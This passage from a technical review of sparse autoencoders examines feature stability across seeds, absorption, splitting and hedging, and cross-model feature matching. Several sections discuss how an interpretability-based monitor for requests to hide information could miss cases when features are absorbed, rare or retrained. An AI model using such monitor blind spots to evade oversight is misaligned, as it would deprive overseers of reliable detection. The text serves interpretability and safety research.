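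Unstable features also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from each group and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. But these results are averages over all text. A feature for requests to hide information might fire on a few tokens in a million, so removing it would barely change the average loss even if it were essential on those tokens.

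A control experiment suggests that the stable features reflect something GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score highly, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

### Why 42% and 75% can both be right

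The 42% comes from a single pair of dictionaries, whereas the 75% is an average over many runs. The two experiments also used different models, sites, dictionary sizes and matching criteria. A third result, from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on feature consistency, is different again:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
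|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M |
| Site | MLP output, layer 6 | Residual stream, layer 7 | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Criterion | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | Nearest neighbour's decoder cosine at least 0.7 | Average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching |
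| Result | 42% | 75% | 0.80 |

The encoder test probably accounts for an important part of the gap between the first two. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of criterion to the same dictionaries. In one set, trained on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% also passed the encoder test. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, the figures were under 10% and under 2%. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were also twice as wide as Gerasimov and colleagues', which lowers agreement, but were trained on eight times as many tokens, which raises it. With so many differences, it isn't possible to say how much each contributed.

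Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 is close to a best case, because for each type of SAE they chose the settings that gave the most agreement. The score is not the percentage of features that matched.

There is also a real conflict over the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose:

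| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU dictionary is more stable than the TopK dictionary and reconstructs about as well, but it uses 91 active features where the TopK dictionary uses 32. Rare and dead features may partly explain the conflict. Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionary had many features that almost never fired, and these lowered its average. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report that reviewers of Paulo and Belrose's paper discussed differences in the number of dead features as a possible explanation, but they leave the question open.

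### Why the dictionaries differ

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the SAE's loss being *non-convex*, meaning it has many separate low points. Training moves downhill from a random start and can end at any of them. This explains why two runs may differ, but not why they differ so much, and Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected more overlap.

A more specific explanation is that some concepts take up several dimensions, which a dictionary can divide in more than one way. Suppose a model stores a compass bearing as a point on a circle. Three features at 0°, 120° and 240° can reproduce any bearing with at most two of them active, and so can three features at 60°, 180° and 300°. If all bearings are equally common, the loss is the same for both sets, yet no feature in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any feature in the other. Bhalla and colleagues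 (2026), as summarized by Gerasimov and colleagues, expect dictionaries to disagree for this reason.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the available dimensions compared with about 80%. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable group in another run well. These results fit the explanation, although the unstable features in GPT-2 span far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

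Agreement also falls when a dictionary has too many features, as in Song and colleagues' test with 160 features for 80 true ones, or too few, because it then has to leave some concepts out. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 80 features on data made from 800, the average cosine similarity between runs was only 0.60. Language makes this worse because a few concepts are common and most are rare. In artificial data with this pattern, SAEs devoted a disproportionate share of their features to the common concepts, so a single dictionary can have more features than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

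The training objective can also constrain the features too little for two dictionaries to agree. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's output, not to reconstruct its activations. SAEs trained this way from different seeds learned quite different features. When the objective also included reconstructing the activations in later layers, the features were similar across seeds again.

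Theory can say when two dictionaries must agree. *Identifiability* is the property that independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and the same feature strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it a "bare minimum" requirement for uses such as oversight. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that guarantees a matching dictionary under strict conditions. Both dictionaries must reconstruct the data perfectly with at most $k$ active features, and no two different sets of strengths may produce the same activation. The data must also include a suitable set of

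$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples, where $d$ is the number of features. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. For 16,384 features with 20 active, it is more than 10¹³⁰. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, and in the 16-feature case TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features with only 50,000 examples, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But no SAE reconstructs a real model's activations perfectly. The theorem shows that agreement is possible even when a dictionary has more features than dimensions, not that training will achieve it.

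### Dictionaries with the same starting weights

Two dictionaries can also agree simply because they started from the same random weights. Features with the same index then start out pointing in the same direction, so a match at the end of training may be left over from initialization.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so they think the paper's good matches probably depend on that shared seed. The same problem affects any comparison between Gemma Scope dictionaries.

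Brzozowski and Chung found the same flaw in the evidence for *archetypal SAEs*, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce instability. Each decoder direction in these SAEs is a weighted average of fixed reference points, obtained by clustering the model's activations. In the original comparisons, both runs started from the same points, so their decoder directions were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different starting directions on Pythia-160M and tracked the average distance (one minus the cosine) from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens, this distance had fallen to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. In a separate test, they started ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared reference points. These SAEs ended up closer together than the archetypal ones, with a one-to-one matching distance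 of 0.11 compared with 0.17. So the agreement came from the shared start, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

Activations often have a large average component, and directions that include it have high cosines whatever else they represent. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between different Pythia reference points from 0.36 to almost zero. High decoder cosines are therefore better evidence of agreement when researchers have centred the activations.

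### How much training data agreement needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With Paulo and Belrose's criterion, the results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Training tokens | TopK variant (BatchTopK): shared with reference | ReLU: shared with reference |
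|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner and was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, when most features still failed the matching test. An SAE can therefore look fully trained by reconstruction, the usual measure, long before its individual features have settled. Even when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner, the two features could be unrelated. In one pair with cosines of around 0.5, one feature was for medical topics and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

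These runs may share the problem that Brzozowski and Chung describe. Ghosh and colleagues give the feature numbers for three matched pairs, and two of those pairs have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). That would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the runs did share a seed, fully independent runs would probably agree less than the runs in the table.

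More data doesn't remove the disagreement entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data approaches the one trained on all of it as the data grows, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. This may explain the remaining disagreement, since more data doesn't determine which features a dictionary learns when two sets fit equally well.

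The choice of training text may also affect agreement. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all gave their runs the same data in the same order, so their figures don't show how well dictionaries trained on different text would agree. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs agree more across seeds when trained on text the model itself generated, perhaps because outside text includes material unlike anything the model was trained on.

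### Making dictionaries agree

The simplest remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. The method requires extra training runs, and it discards features that only one run found, so a rare concept that an operator wants to monitor could disappear from the dictionary.

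Jedryszek and Crook found that penalizing large weights in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m raised the fraction of live features shared between dictionaries from under 2% to about 35%, but also killed about 90% of the features. In the dictionary they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. By these figures, the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would have learned much the same ones, but they didn't test this.

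*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, instead changes the encoder, fixing the inner product between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this improved agreement between seeds compared with standard TopK SAEs, and the gap widened during training.

*Beyond SAEs* removes the encoder. An ordinary encoder estimates every feature's strength in a single step, and its errors affect how the decoder directions change. The replacement method, ConSDL, searches for the best strengths for each activation before it updates the dictionary. Across two language models and two image models, the average decoder cosine between seeds was 0.84. That is 17.6% higher than the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between the strengths of matched features improved more, by 13.3% over the best SAE type. ConSDL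 takes more computation to train, and the largest language model tested was Pythia-160M.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" to mean that a single dictionary represents the same underlying feature with the same dictionary feature across samples, rather than that two dictionaries agree. They attribute splitting and absorption to a lack of this consistency, and add a training penalty to encourage it. The penalty could indirectly help with matching, since a dictionary with fewer arbitrary exceptions should be easier to match.

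Some remedies increase agreement by training the dictionaries to agree. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe, trains several SAEs in parallel and pushes them toward similar features. This may well produce a better dictionary, but a match between SAEs trained this way is not independent evidence that a feature is real.

### The case for measuring consistency

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Otherwise, they say, nobody can tell whether a finding about a feature will survive retraining, and researchers have to start describing features again with each new dictionary. They accept that a dictionary can be useful for exploratory work without being unique, but they want evidence of stability when a safety check or a causal claim depends on particular features.

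There is some evidence that agreement is a useful measure. On artificial data, *Beyond SAEs* found a correlation of 0.90 between how well dictionaries agreed across seeds and how well they recovered the true features. Song and colleagues matched features in Pythia-160M and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. But dictionaries can also score high because they share a seed or because they reconstruct less, as the ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 did. The score is therefore only informative together with the explained variance and a description of what differed between the runs.

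An average also hides the difference between common and rare features. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, the 33 most frequent features had an average cosine of 0.96 with their partners. The 127 rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. An operator whose alarm depends on a rare feature should therefore train a few more dictionaries on the old model and check whether the feature reappears in them. If it doesn't, its absence from the new model's dictionary is not evidence that the new model lacks the concept.

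## Splitting, merging and absorption when dictionary size changes

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, so two dictionaries of the same model can have different sizes. Gemma Scope, for example, has dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. When the sizes differ, many features in one dictionary have no single counterpart in the other. In an early example, Bricken and colleagues found that their feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They called this *feature splitting* and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the model's true list of features.

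### Moving features from a large dictionary to a small one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Then they added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covers that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

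Testing every combination of features would take too long, so decoder cosine similarity served as a shortcut. Adding features with no neighbour above 0.7 in the smaller dictionary tended to lower its error, while adding closer ones tended to raise it. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were new relative to the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosines of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Between dictionaries of equal size, 94% of features had a neighbour above 0.7, so most of the 43% is due to the change in size.

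The other 879 features overlap with what the small dictionary already covers. Leask and colleagues linked every pair with a cosine above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole. The swaps almost always lowered the number of active features, so the larger dictionary represented similar information more sparsely. Some groups were simple splits. In others, one feature of the large dictionary resembled several in the small one. This can happen, for example, when a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and activate only one. These nine features add no information, even though they look like finer concepts.

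The 0.7 threshold doesn't carry over to other models. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features, the threshold was about 0.4. A best cosine of 0.5 therefore suggests that a feature is missing where the threshold is 0.7, but already covered where it is 0.4.

Leask and colleagues also tried to break features into parts by training a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of one SAE. The second dictionary had 2,304 features, with about four active per direction. It split the Albert Einstein feature into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split the Android feature into mobile phones, operating systems and, oddly, Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the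 features of ordinary SAEs of similar size. But they explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the large dictionary's features are not just combinations of these parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. But if they are right, the fraction of one model's features that also appear in another is defined only for a given pair of dictionary sizes.

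### Absorption in the first-letter task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured absorption with a spelling task, where the right answer is always known. They asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and recorded the residual stream at that word. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, for each letter and looked in each Gemma Scope dictionary for the feature closest to each probe. No dictionary did as well as the probes.

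In one layer 3 dictionary, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it never fires on *short*. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's spelling of *short* far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model still represents the fact that *short* starts with S, but monitoring only feature 6510 would miss this.

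Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with both width and sparsity. Their count is probably too low because it includes a word only if the main features for its letter are all inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling.

They also proved that the sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Let $f_1$ be the direction of a general concept and $f_2$ that of a specific one, at right angles, where $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general feature detects $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and adds $f_1$, while the specific one detects $f_2$ and adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$. When both concepts are present, the features fire with strengths $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

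$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, but the total strength is $2-\delta$, which is lowest under full absorption. The proof allows the second direction to be longer than 1. With unit directions, absorption reduces the total strength by less, as in the earlier *lion* example.

Absorption can also be partial. In a toy model where the general concept varied in strength, the feature for that concept fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific concept was also present, and did not fire at all when the general concept was somewhat weaker. An alarm triggered only by strong firing would miss both cases.

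### Why general features disappear

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains splitting and absorption as two ways out of the same problem. The argument concerns dictionaries that minimize the L1 loss as well as possible. Suppose a dictionary has a *dog* feature and a *labrador* feature, and let $z$ be the strength of *labrador* and $\bar z$ its average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

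$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min \frac{z-\bar z}{\bar z},\ \max \frac{z-\bar z}{\bar z}\right]$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the tokens on which *dog* is off. Every labrador is a dog, so on those tokens $z$ is always 0 and the interval shrinks to the single value −1. The cosine must then be 1, which would make the two features identical. A dictionary can avoid this by replacing *dog* with a feature for each breed, which is splitting. Or it can keep *dog* but silence it on labradors, which is absorption. Either way, the features no longer fire together.

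Splitting also has no natural end point. Whenever two features fire on the same token, replacing them with a single feature pointing along their sum would lower the L1 penalty. If the dictionary's size were unlimited, an optimal dictionary could have a separate feature for every data point, although data points along the same ray can share one.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features on the kind of text the SAE was trained on, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a feature for French loanwords was active whenever a feature for words like "as" was. These violations further suggest that the relations between features change with the text. The theory covers the L1 loss with an ideal encoder and gives necessary but not sufficient conditions. Chanin and colleagues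 found absorption in TopK dictionaries too, so it isn't specific to L1. If Dorrell is right, the absence of a general feature from a large dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Other concepts split because they have several dimensions, like the compass bearing in the previous section. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that days of the week, colours and temperatures lie along curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along such a shape changed the model's output smoothly. A dictionary can capture a shape with a small group of features that fire together, or cover it with many features that each respond to one stretch of it. The SAEs in the study mixed the two inefficiently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that a concept must split if it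 has more dimensions than the number of features that may fire together and the reconstruction has to be accurate.

For such concepts, matching groups of features makes more sense than matching single ones. Bhalla and colleagues identify the groups by looking at which features tend to fire together and which tend not to. The method recovered the known shapes in artificial data, but they consider it unreliable for real models, where many features have mixed roles.

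### Narrow dictionaries mix concepts

A small dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls *hedging*. If a dictionary has no room for a concept, the features for correlated concepts include part of that concept's direction.

In one toy case, the dictionary has only one feature, and a general concept appears alone 30% of the time and together with a specific one 10% of the time. If the feature points along the general concept, the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the specific concept lowers the error to 0.07. A sparsity penalty doesn't remove the tilt, because the tilted feature fires no more often than the untilted one. When two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative component of the other.

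Hedging was measured in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary, continuing training and recording how far the old directions moved along the new ones. Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, the old directions moved much more in those with 4,096 features or fewer, but they moved to some extent at every size. In one case study, a single added feature came to respond to stylesheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most was for the HTML attribute that links to them.

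A single leak has little effect on matching, since the tilted feature in the toy case still has a cosine of 0.96 with the clean direction. A dozen leaks of the same size would lower the cosine to 0.69, just below the usual threshold. The smallest dictionary in the stitching experiment had only 768 features, so some of the 657 "new" features may be clean versions of concepts that this dictionary represented only in mixed form.

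### The wrong number of active features

Even a dictionary that is wide enough can mix concepts if its L0, the number of features active per token, is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts exactly. At an L0 of 18 many features were still correct, but at 5 every feature was a mixture. The mixtures reconstructed the data better than the true features did at the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Someone comparing dictionaries by reconstruction at a low L0 would therefore reject the correct one. Raising L0 to 11 later in training did not fully repair a dictionary that had started too low.

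In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on more than 100 classification tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The best value seems to depend on the test, though. In the first-letter task, which relied on a single feature per letter, the cleanest features appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half.

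If one dictionary has a suitable L0 and the other's is too low, nearly all of the second dictionary's directions will be inaccurate, and fewer features will match. If both L0s are too low, the dictionaries may match misleadingly well, because correlations in the text cause both to mix the same features.

### What happens to a match count

The table compares two invented dictionaries of the same model, one with four features and one with six.

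| Small dictionary | Large dictionary | Decoder cosine | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | Arabic script | 0.95 | One-to-one |
| Punctuation | Commas, full stops, question marks | 0.75, 0.65, 0.60 | Split |
| Tax, fraud | Tax fraud | 0.71, 0.71 | Merged |
| None | Chess openings | At most 0.30 | Unmatched |

At a threshold of 0.7, all four features in the small dictionary have a nearest neighbour in the large one, a match rate of 100%. In the other direction, three of six do (50%). A one-to-one rule finds three pairs, or 75% of the small dictionary. Only the Arabic script feature has a true single counterpart. The transport plans of Suvorikova and colleagues can record the split and the merger, which none of these percentages show.

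A difference in dictionary size can by itself make the percentage of matched features very small. If one dictionary has 768 features and the other has 98,304, one-to-one matching can pair at most 768 features, or 0.8% of the larger dictionary, however similar the two are.

Absorption has the opposite effect on counts based on direction, because it leaves the general feature's decoder direction unchanged, as in the *lion* example. Suppose the operator's new dictionary has a feature for tax fraud that has absorbed requests to hide income. The feature for requests to hide information would look like a perfect match, but the alarm would not go off for requests to hide income. The operator could find this failure by testing the alarm on labelled examples of many specific kinds of request.

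### Nested dictionaries

One response is to change how the dictionary is trained. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. The largest has 65,536 features, and the smaller dictionaries, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features, must each reconstruct the activations on their own. If a general feature in the innermost dictionary did not activate on *short*, no specialized feature outside that dictionary could compensate in its reconstruction. This removes much of the incentive for absorption.

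For Gemma 2 2B with 40 active features per token, they report:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train. On most measures, they held steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other types often got worse. Jin and colleagues report that their consistency penalty also reduces splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction.

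However, the inner levels are narrow dictionaries, which makes them prone to hedging. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues argue that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption and hedging push a general feature's detector in opposite directions, so they gave each level its own weight in the loss to make the errors cancel. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features. In Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries that gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting, probing and one test of removing a single concept. Higher weights did better on a second concept-removal test, which they could not explain. One weight per level can't always balance every feature, and they expect some absorption and hedging to remain. For matching,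 the inner levels are a good place to look for general concepts, but their directions are also the most likely to mix concepts.

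## Pairing separately trained dictionaries across different models

Researchers can train a dictionary on each of two separately trained models, then look for matching features. This is harder than matching dictionaries of one model, whose agreement sets a rough upper limit on what to expect across models. In an early attempt in 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran the same text through two one-layer transformers, correlated their features' activations, and found pairs that responded to the same concepts. Later researchers applied the method to larger models and examined whether the matched features also have similar geometric relations to one another.

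### A transformer and a model without attention

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) ran the most carefully controlled of these comparisons in *Towards Universality*. They paired Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary, called its *state*, from one token to the next. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, the Pile. For each model, they trained one SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer (12 layers in Pythia, 24 in Mamba). They then ran 1 million tokens through both models and recorded each Pythia feature's highest Pearson correlation with any Mamba feature in any layer.

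The average of these best correlations was 0.68. More than 55% of Pythia's features had a best correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95. Because each feature's match is the best of about 590,000 candidates, some of this similarity could be due to chance. To measure this, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia against random SAEs of the same size and sparsity, and the average almost never exceeded 0.2.

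They also ran two controls that change less than the architecture. One compares Pythia with another Pythia trained from a different seed, and the other compares two sets of dictionaries trained on the same Pythia. The average best correlations were:

| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Same Pythia, new dictionary seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| TopK dictionaries | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
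| Dictionaries twice as wide | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Code instead of general web text | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Models of 2.8 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

In the main experiment, retraining the dictionary on the same model lowers the average correlation from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Switching to another Pythia lowers it by a further 0.08, and switching to Mamba by another 0.04. Retraining the dictionary alone therefore accounts for about 60% of the total drop. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best correlation in Mamba was within 0.05 of the best correlation in the other Pythia.

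The effect of architecture is probably somewhat larger than 0.04, because Mamba has 24 dictionaries and the other Pythia has only 12. Each Pythia feature therefore has twice as many candidate matches in Mamba, which can only raise its best correlation there.

The averages also depend on the direction of the search. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's features gives an average of 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba having a larger share of simple features. The gap is wider with RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network. Pythia's features average 0.61 in RWKV, while RWKV's features average 0.49 in Pythia.

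Each feature is paired with its nearest neighbour, and several features can share the same one, so none of these figures measures one-to-one matches. At most 55% of features have a one-to-one match above 0.7.

### Why neurons hide the similarity

Wang and colleagues ran the same search on neurons instead of SAE features. The average best correlation fell to 0.29, and fewer than 15% of neurons had a best correlation above 0.4. Superposition can produce this result even when two models represent the same concepts. Suppose a neuron in one model responds only to French text, while the most similar neuron in the other responds equally to French text and nine unrelated concepts. If the ten concepts vary independently and by the same amount, the two neurons have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. A dictionary that separates the ten concepts would recover a French feature in each model,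 and the two features would match almost perfectly.

The comparison with neurons is good evidence that SAEs find something the two models share. It doesn't show that the dictionaries fully separate the concepts, since two dictionaries that mix the same concepts would also match well.

### Simple features match best

The feature pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly trivial. Wang and colleagues found that these features responded to single words, prefixes, digits or punctuation marks. Two features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. Features for broader ideas usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when a person would say both were about the same thing. In one such pair, with a correlation of 0.36, the Pythia feature responded to kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and hymns, and the Mamba feature responded to long words related to books, videos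 and events.

Two features can fire on the same theme but at different strengths, which lowers their correlation. For example, both may fire on hymns and treatises, but one fires hardest on hymns and the other on treatises. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate features' complexity from 1 to 4, and the more complex features had lower best correlations in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Features whose best correlation was below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

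This makes it hard to prove that a feature is missing. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low correlation can mean that the other model lacks the concept or that its feature for the concept responds most strongly to different examples. The operator's feature for requests to hide information represents a broad idea rather than a word, so even a good counterpart might correlate at only 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would reject it, and a threshold low enough to accept it would also accept many only loosely related features. The operator could settle such cases by checking the candidates on labelled requests.

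Matched features tend to appear at similar relative depths. For a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12, the best match was usually around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. Someone who trains only one dictionary on a new model can use this to help choose a layer.

### A shared algorithm

Wang and colleagues also compared a *circuit*, a group of components that together perform one step of a computation. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, language models tend to predict B next. In transformers, two attention heads are mainly responsible for this prediction. One records at each position which token came before it. When A appears again, the other looks up the position that followed the first A.

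To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a text with a different token in place of B, copied selected internal values from that run into the original one, and measured how far the score for B fell. The state at layer 17 mattered most. Information about A and B entered it one token after B, through a small filter that combines neighbouring tokens. Mamba therefore stores the pair and retrieves it later, much as a transformer does, but they don't know why it stores the pair one position later than necessary.

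The comparison is qualitative and covers one simple circuit. Its interventions are on Mamba's components, not on the matched features. It therefore supports the idea that the two models solve this task similarly, but it doesn't show that the features in a matched pair have the same function.

### Comparing the geometry of matched features

Correlation treats each pair of features in isolation. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead tested whether matched features have the same relations to one another. If *king* and *queen* point in similar directions in one model, their partners should do so in the other, even if the two models use unrelated axes. The procedure has five steps:

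1. Run the same text through both models and pair each feature of the smaller model with the feature of the larger one that correlates with it most.
2. Drop a pair if either feature has a space, a line break, a padding token or common punctuation among its five strongest tokens, or if the two features' five strongest tokens have no word in common.
3. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and remove cases in which several features share one partner.
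4. Put the decoder directions of the remaining features into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with partners in the same row.
5. Score how similar the tables are, and compare the result with the score after shuffling the rows of one table.

They used two scores that don't change when a model's space is rotated. *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its main axes. It then finds a weighted sum of the axes of $X$ and a weighted sum of the axes of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. It finds further pairs of sums the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

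*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) uses distances. For every two features $i$ and $j$ it computes

$$D^X_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad D^Y_{ij} = \|y_i - y_j\|$$

and then takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. A high score means that features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Middle layers generally scored highest, and the first layer of each model showed no significant similarity to any other layer tested.

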